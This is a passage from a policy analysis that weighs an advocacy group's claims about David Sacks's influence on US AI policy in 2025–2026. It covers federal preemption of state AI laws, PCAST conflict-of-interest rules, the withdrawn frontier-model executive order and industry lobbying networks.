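In November the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against AI misuse, separate from the litigation task force set up to fight state laws. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the new group as the department's main link to the White House's "Super Intelligence Force".

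### The case for preemption

The practical argument for overriding state AI laws is that complying with many different ones is expensive. Thirty-eight states have passed nearly 100 AI measures, by Just Security's count. A company that offers one model nationwide must either follow the strictest rule everywhere or build different versions for different states. Large companies can afford the lawyers more easily than startups can. Adam Thierer of R Street also argues that AI becomes more useful as more people use it, so barriers between states make it worse as well as more expensive (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*).

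Sacks himself made a constitutional argument. In a post quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), he wrote that when a company develops a model in one state, trains it in another and delivers it over a national network, "that is clearly interstate commerce". The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts can strike down state laws whose burden on that commerce clearly outweighs their local benefits. Thierer wants Congress to settle the matter instead of waiting years for courts to rule on one law at a time.

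The third argument is that Chinese competitors gain if American developers spend time and money complying with conflicting rules. Trump made this case in the White House's December order, which describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy".

The cost argument is the best of these. Even the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* accepts that fifty sets of rules are a real problem for companies. The China argument is much harder to assess, because the order contains no estimate of how much any state law has slowed an American developer.

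### The case against it

Opponents mainly object that the White House would remove state rules without putting much in their place. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, looked at earlier technologies and found that Congress doesn't typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. Major preemption laws have usually been bipartisan deals in which companies accepted one federal rule to avoid many state ones. The Framework fits that pattern poorly, though the 2026 bills fit it better. Just Security points out that the Framework includes no pre-release safety tests for advanced models and nothing on AI discrimination in hiring or lending.

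States also tend to act first. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled and that the Obernolte-Trahan draft would turn a floor for AI rules into a ceiling. AI changes so quickly that three years is a long time for a freeze.

Sacks's constitutional point doesn't resolve this. Congress may regulate AI because it crosses state lines, but it doesn't follow that states may not, since they regulate many products made elsewhere.

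The opposition includes many conservatives. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the 2025 moratorium, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*. Heritage, a conservative think tank, dislikes California's and Colorado's AI rules as much as Sacks does, but it wants Congress to block only those kinds of law. Blackburn has gone further and written her own national AI bill. The law firm Alston & Bird found that her March 2026 draft broadly follows the White House's priorities but differs on copyright and developers' liability. Republican opposition is one of the main reasons preemption hasn't passed, though RDP tends to present preemption as something the industry bought from Republicans.

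### The harms RDP blames on Sacks

RDP holds Sacks responsible for an investment bubble, lost jobs, higher energy prices and harm to children. It often has reasonable evidence that these problems exist, but poor evidence that Sacks caused them.

RDP's claim about the bubble relies on Jason Furman's estimate of data centers' share of US growth in the first half of 2025, but his calculation covered investment in information-processing equipment and software, a broader category. He also cautioned that without the AI boom, other parts of the economy would probably have grown faster. A more basic problem is that the first half of 2025 ended three weeks before the Action Plan came out, so the plan can't have caused that growth.

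Events in 2026 support RDP somewhat better. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, and Smith connects the fall to the prospect of a Democratic Congress. If Smith is right, investors believed light regulation was worth a great deal to these companies. But the fall still isn't the financial crisis RDP warned about, and share prices can fall for many reasons at once.

RDP says that data centers have contributed to increases in local energy costs of "as much as 267%". The number comes from a September 2025 Bloomberg News analysis, which compared wholesale electricity prices near data centers with those of five years earlier. It is the top of the range rather than a typical increase, and wholesale prices are only one part of a household bill. More than four of the five years passed before Sacks took office, so faster permits can't explain most of the rise, though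 they could add to demand for power in the future. The White House acknowledged the problem in the Framework, where it asked Congress to make sure that households don't pay more because of new data centers.

On jobs, RDP cites the journalist Brian Merchant's collection of workers' accounts, as well as companies that named AI as the reason for layoffs. The accounts are worth taking seriously, though a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Neither kind of evidence shows how many people would have kept their jobs under a different federal policy. Employers were adopting chatbots before Trump returned to office, and the state laws that Sacks wanted to override mostly don't restrict layoffs.

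Harm to children has the closest link to policy, because states were passing laws to protect them and the White House wanted to limit what states could do. But Congress did not preempt those laws while Sacks was czar, so they stayed in force. The lawsuits RDP lists concern products that OpenAI, Character Technologies and xAI designed and released. Sacks can fairly take some blame for discouraging new safeguards, but RDP names no state that dropped a child-safety law because of him.

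## Influence after the czar post and the wider industry network

Press reports largely support RDP's third claim, that Sacks kept shaping AI policy after he left the czar post in March 2026. He still had direct access to Trump, and in May he helped stop an executive order on advanced AI models hours before the scheduled signing. But he did so by phone, which makes his seat on PCAST less important than RDP suggests.

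### What PCAST can do

The order that created the current council, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), gives it only an advisory role. PCAST cannot write rules, award money or direct agencies. Its members gather views from outside government and answer requests for analysis from the president or the co-chairs. When the co-chairs request scientific and technical information, agencies must give it to the council as far as the law allows.

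The order also makes the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto a co-chair automatically. On paper, Sacks therefore had the seat from the start of the administration, and PCAST gave him no new formal powers when he stepped down. The order's literal text gives him no claim to the seat without the adviser's title. Trump can change or ignore those terms, and reporters still described Sacks as the council's chair in November 2026. The council expires on January 23, 2027, unless Trump extends it.

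The White House named the first 13 appointees in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Larry Ellison of Oracle, the investor Marc Andreessen and David Friedberg, who co-hosts *All-In* with Sacks. RDP's count of 12 industry figures is correct, and *Scientific American* got the same number, according to Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The exception is John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize.

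In its July newsletter, the Revolving Door Project adds that all 12 have "significant AI investments". That is obvious for Huang and Zuckerberg, but the description fits less well for Jacob DeWitte of the nuclear company Oklo, Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Fred Ehrsam of the crypto exchange Coinbase (affiliations as listed in FASEB's *Washington Update*). DeWitte and Mumgaard could profit by selling power to data centers, but their main business isn't AI.

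The council is unusual by past standards. Two-thirds of the 30 members of Biden's council belonged to the national academies of sciences, engineering and medicine, according to *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* (Mervis, 2026). The balance could still change, since the order allows 24 members and the White House promised more appointments "in the near future", as the physics organization AIP noted. RDP still counted 13 members in July.

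### Which ethics rules apply

PCAST members are unpaid, and which conflict-of-interest rules apply to them depends on how the White House classifies them. A member who is an SGE comes under section 208, the same criminal ban that applied to Sacks as czar, but with broader exceptions. The appointing official can waive the ban for a member of a federal advisory committee by certifying that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. When the committee discusses policy for a whole industry, an ethics office regulation also exempts conflicts from a member's outside job, but not from the member's shares. If Zuckerberg were an SGE, he could advise on AI regulation despite working for Meta, but would probably need a waiver for his Meta stock.

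Section 208 doesn't cover a member who serves as a "representative" of an industry, because such a person isn't a government employee. Trump's order refers to "distinguished individuals and representatives" but doesn't specify how members are classified. It also doesn't specify whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires public meetings and records, applies to PCAST. Special government employees on advisory committees usually file their financial disclosures confidentially, so outsiders would learn little about their holdings either way.

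Section 208 covers only official work, so Sacks needs no waiver to call the president in a private capacity. Leaving the czar post may therefore have reduced the restrictions on him without much changing his access to the president. RDP would have a stronger case if it focused on that possibility instead of on the council.

### The executive order of May and June 2026

The best test of Sacks's influence is an executive order the White House drafted in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities. Anthropic had limited the model's release because it feared criminals would use it against critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

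*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) analyzes a leaked draft. Most of it concerned the government's own defenses, including a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Under Section 3, the disputed part, agencies would design a voluntary process in which a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", then let the government and "trusted partners" test the model before release. The National Security Agency would run the classified tests that set the threshold. The drafters wrote that nothing in the section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

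Accounts differ on whether 90 days was the maximum or the minimum review period. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reported up to 90 days before release, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at least 90 days.

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an order the next day. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

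RDP says that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg talked Trump out of the AI executive order. All three spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). An official quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said Sacks called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* also credits the three men, and adds that they had allies on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

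These accounts rely on anonymous sources, who may have had their own reasons to blame or flatter Sacks. One told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". But that was presumably already true on Wednesday, when his staff were inviting executives to watch him sign, so it wouldn't explain what changed overnight. The calls are the most likely explanation, though it is harder to say how much Sacks's call mattered compared with the other two.

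Trump signed a new version of the order on June 2. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), he had "watered down" the 90-day review after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was too long. RDP is right that the order got weaker, but wrong to say that the first version "would have regulated" frontier models, because companies could have ignored the review process.

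White House spokesman Kush Desai defended this kind of access, telling Basu that Trump listens to "a variety of opinions from a variety of subject matter experts" and that his open line to technology leaders had helped widen America's lead. Presidents should hear from people who build the technology, and Trump also heard from the other side. Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein criticize the process. Officials had negotiated a text, and a few private calls undid it before anyone inside the government could answer the objections.

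### Who has run AI policy since March

RDP overstates Sacks's role when it says he is "still directing" the White House's AI agenda. For eight months, as the administration dealt with advancing AI models, Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, was the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler", according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Wiles coordinated the agencies that worked on AI. Sacks wasn't running the policy, though he had considerable power because he could reach the president and sometimes change his mind.

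After Sacks left, his ally Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser who had worked at Andreessen's venture firm, "carried the torch" for him, according to *Trump's call for "AI Force" sets off weekend scramble* (Curi, 2026). Curi also reported in September that Sacks was still talking to Trump and arguing for light regulation, though people close to him doubted that he would return as czar.

Trump chose Jay Clayton instead. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reported on October 4 that Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI. Curi had predicted that investment conflicts might push Trump toward someone already in the administration, and Clayton was already national intelligence chief.

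At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A month earlier, Sacks had described fears about AI as "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The force's agenda shows little sign of his influence, although commissioning a report falls far short of regulation.

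### The people in the tracker

RDP's AI Villains tracker extends the argument beyond Sacks to people with very different kinds of influence, as four examples show.

**Michael Kratsios** has influence because of his office. He worked for the investor Peter Thiel, became the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then joined Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. He now runs the White House science office and co-chairs PCAST. The Revolving Door Project reports that Scale has won seven Defense Department contracts worth $12.3 million in Trump's second term, but doesn't report that Kratsios had any part in awarding them. A better example of his influence is Tech Force, his program to bring roughly 1,000 technologists into government for two years. Under the program, recruiting from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Palantir is official policy.

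**Marc Andreessen** has no full-time government job. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has stakes in more than 100 AI companies, and RDP says 40% of the firm's new capital in 2026 went to AI. He said in December 2024 that he was spending half his time at Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate helping to choose staff. Krishnan and Scott Kupor both came from his firm. Kupor was its first employee and runs the federal government's personnel office. Helping to choose officials who already share his views may work better for an investor than lobbying them later, though every president's donors and friends do the same.

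**Chris Lehane**, OpenAI's top lobbyist, advised on the creation of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that spent over $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, in a New York congressional primary. RDP also describes a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism," in which OpenAI backs similar, milder laws in large states until they amount to a national standard, since Congress hasn't preempted state laws. Semafor reported that the White House had given OpenAI a green light for this, despite Trump's order against state AI laws.

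Leading the Future can be beaten despite its money. It started with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Hashim and Irwin wrote in October that groups favoring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

**Dean Ball** went from drafting the AI Action Plan in the White House to a job as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. The Revolving Door Project treats him as part of the same network as Sacks, but the two disagree on important questions. Before the May order, Ball had co-written a proposal for a "kick the tires" period, much like the voluntary testing in Section 3. In July, he predicted that the administration would create legal risk for users of Chinese AI models. Sacks wondered publicly whether Ball was "confessing to a regulatory capture strategy",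 according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

### Innovation Council Action

Some of the best evidence of Sacks's continuing political ties came from journalists rather than RDP. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit led by former White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, campaigns for Trump's AI agenda. When it launched in March 2026, promising to spend $100 million on the midterm elections, Sacks said it would "play a critical role".

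*Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported on November 6 that a Utah company filing lists three directors for Innovation Council. Two of them, Mark Woolway and Brian Murray, are the president and chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, Sacks's venture capital firm. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a fundraiser for Vice President JD Vance. Craft replied that it "is not a donor or involved in the group" and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

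Craft's denial could be true, and the filing doesn't show who pays for the group or whether Sacks directs it. Still, two of three board seats seem unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since Sacks had endorsed the group and its social media account repeats his arguments.

Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* searched federal and state records in June for signs of the $100 million and found no election spending, only a defunct political committee and a YouTube video with 15 views. A spokesperson said earlier reports of the group's spending plans were accurate and unrelated to that committee. By November, Hashim had still found no record of donations to other committees, though the group had sponsored a policy event with Breitbart News and registered a lobbyist. The group is a type of nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much it raised.

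### The former Biden officials

In the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), Aya Dardari lists former Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at the defense contractor Palantir. RDP wants Democrats to keep such people out of senior posts in a future administration, particularly in AI policy and procurement.

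The total depends on the Revolving Door Project's broad definition of the industry, which includes consulting firms with AI clients and investment firms that prominently back AI startups, as well as developers. The officials on the list took industry jobs after leaving government, whereas Sacks held industry investments while making policy. RDP's interest in both problems suggests that it is biased against corporate power more than toward a party, although it plainly hopes that Democrats will act on its advice.

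### The dispute over regulatory capture

Sacks in turn accuses the companies that want regulation of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI called for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI, he told them that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to an approval process that would replace product liability.

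Part of this is persuasive. Government approval, like a patchwork of state laws, would burden startups more than large companies, and letting the leading developers coordinate could reduce competition as well as risk. But the position also suits an investor in hundreds of startups, so it does not rebut RDP's point about Sacks's own interests. His reliance on liability is also in tension with the National Policy Framework, which would have shielded developers from state penalties for other people's misuse of their models.

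AI companies disagree about policy, which is also a problem for RDP because it often writes as though the industry wanted one thing. OpenAI supported the May order that Musk and Zuckerberg opposed. In June it called for an international organization that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Sacks has opposed both ideas, so if he was serving the industry in those disputes, he was serving some companies against others.

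RDP would reply that OpenAI and Anthropic have their own interests at stake. It points out that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than OpenAI's $2.22 million, and rejects the company's reputation as the ethical alternative. It suspects Lehane of supporting state rules to weaken them. RDP and Sacks therefore both suspect that AI companies ask for regulation out of self-interest, but RDP wants tougher rules written without the companies, while Sacks would rely mostly on the market and the courts.
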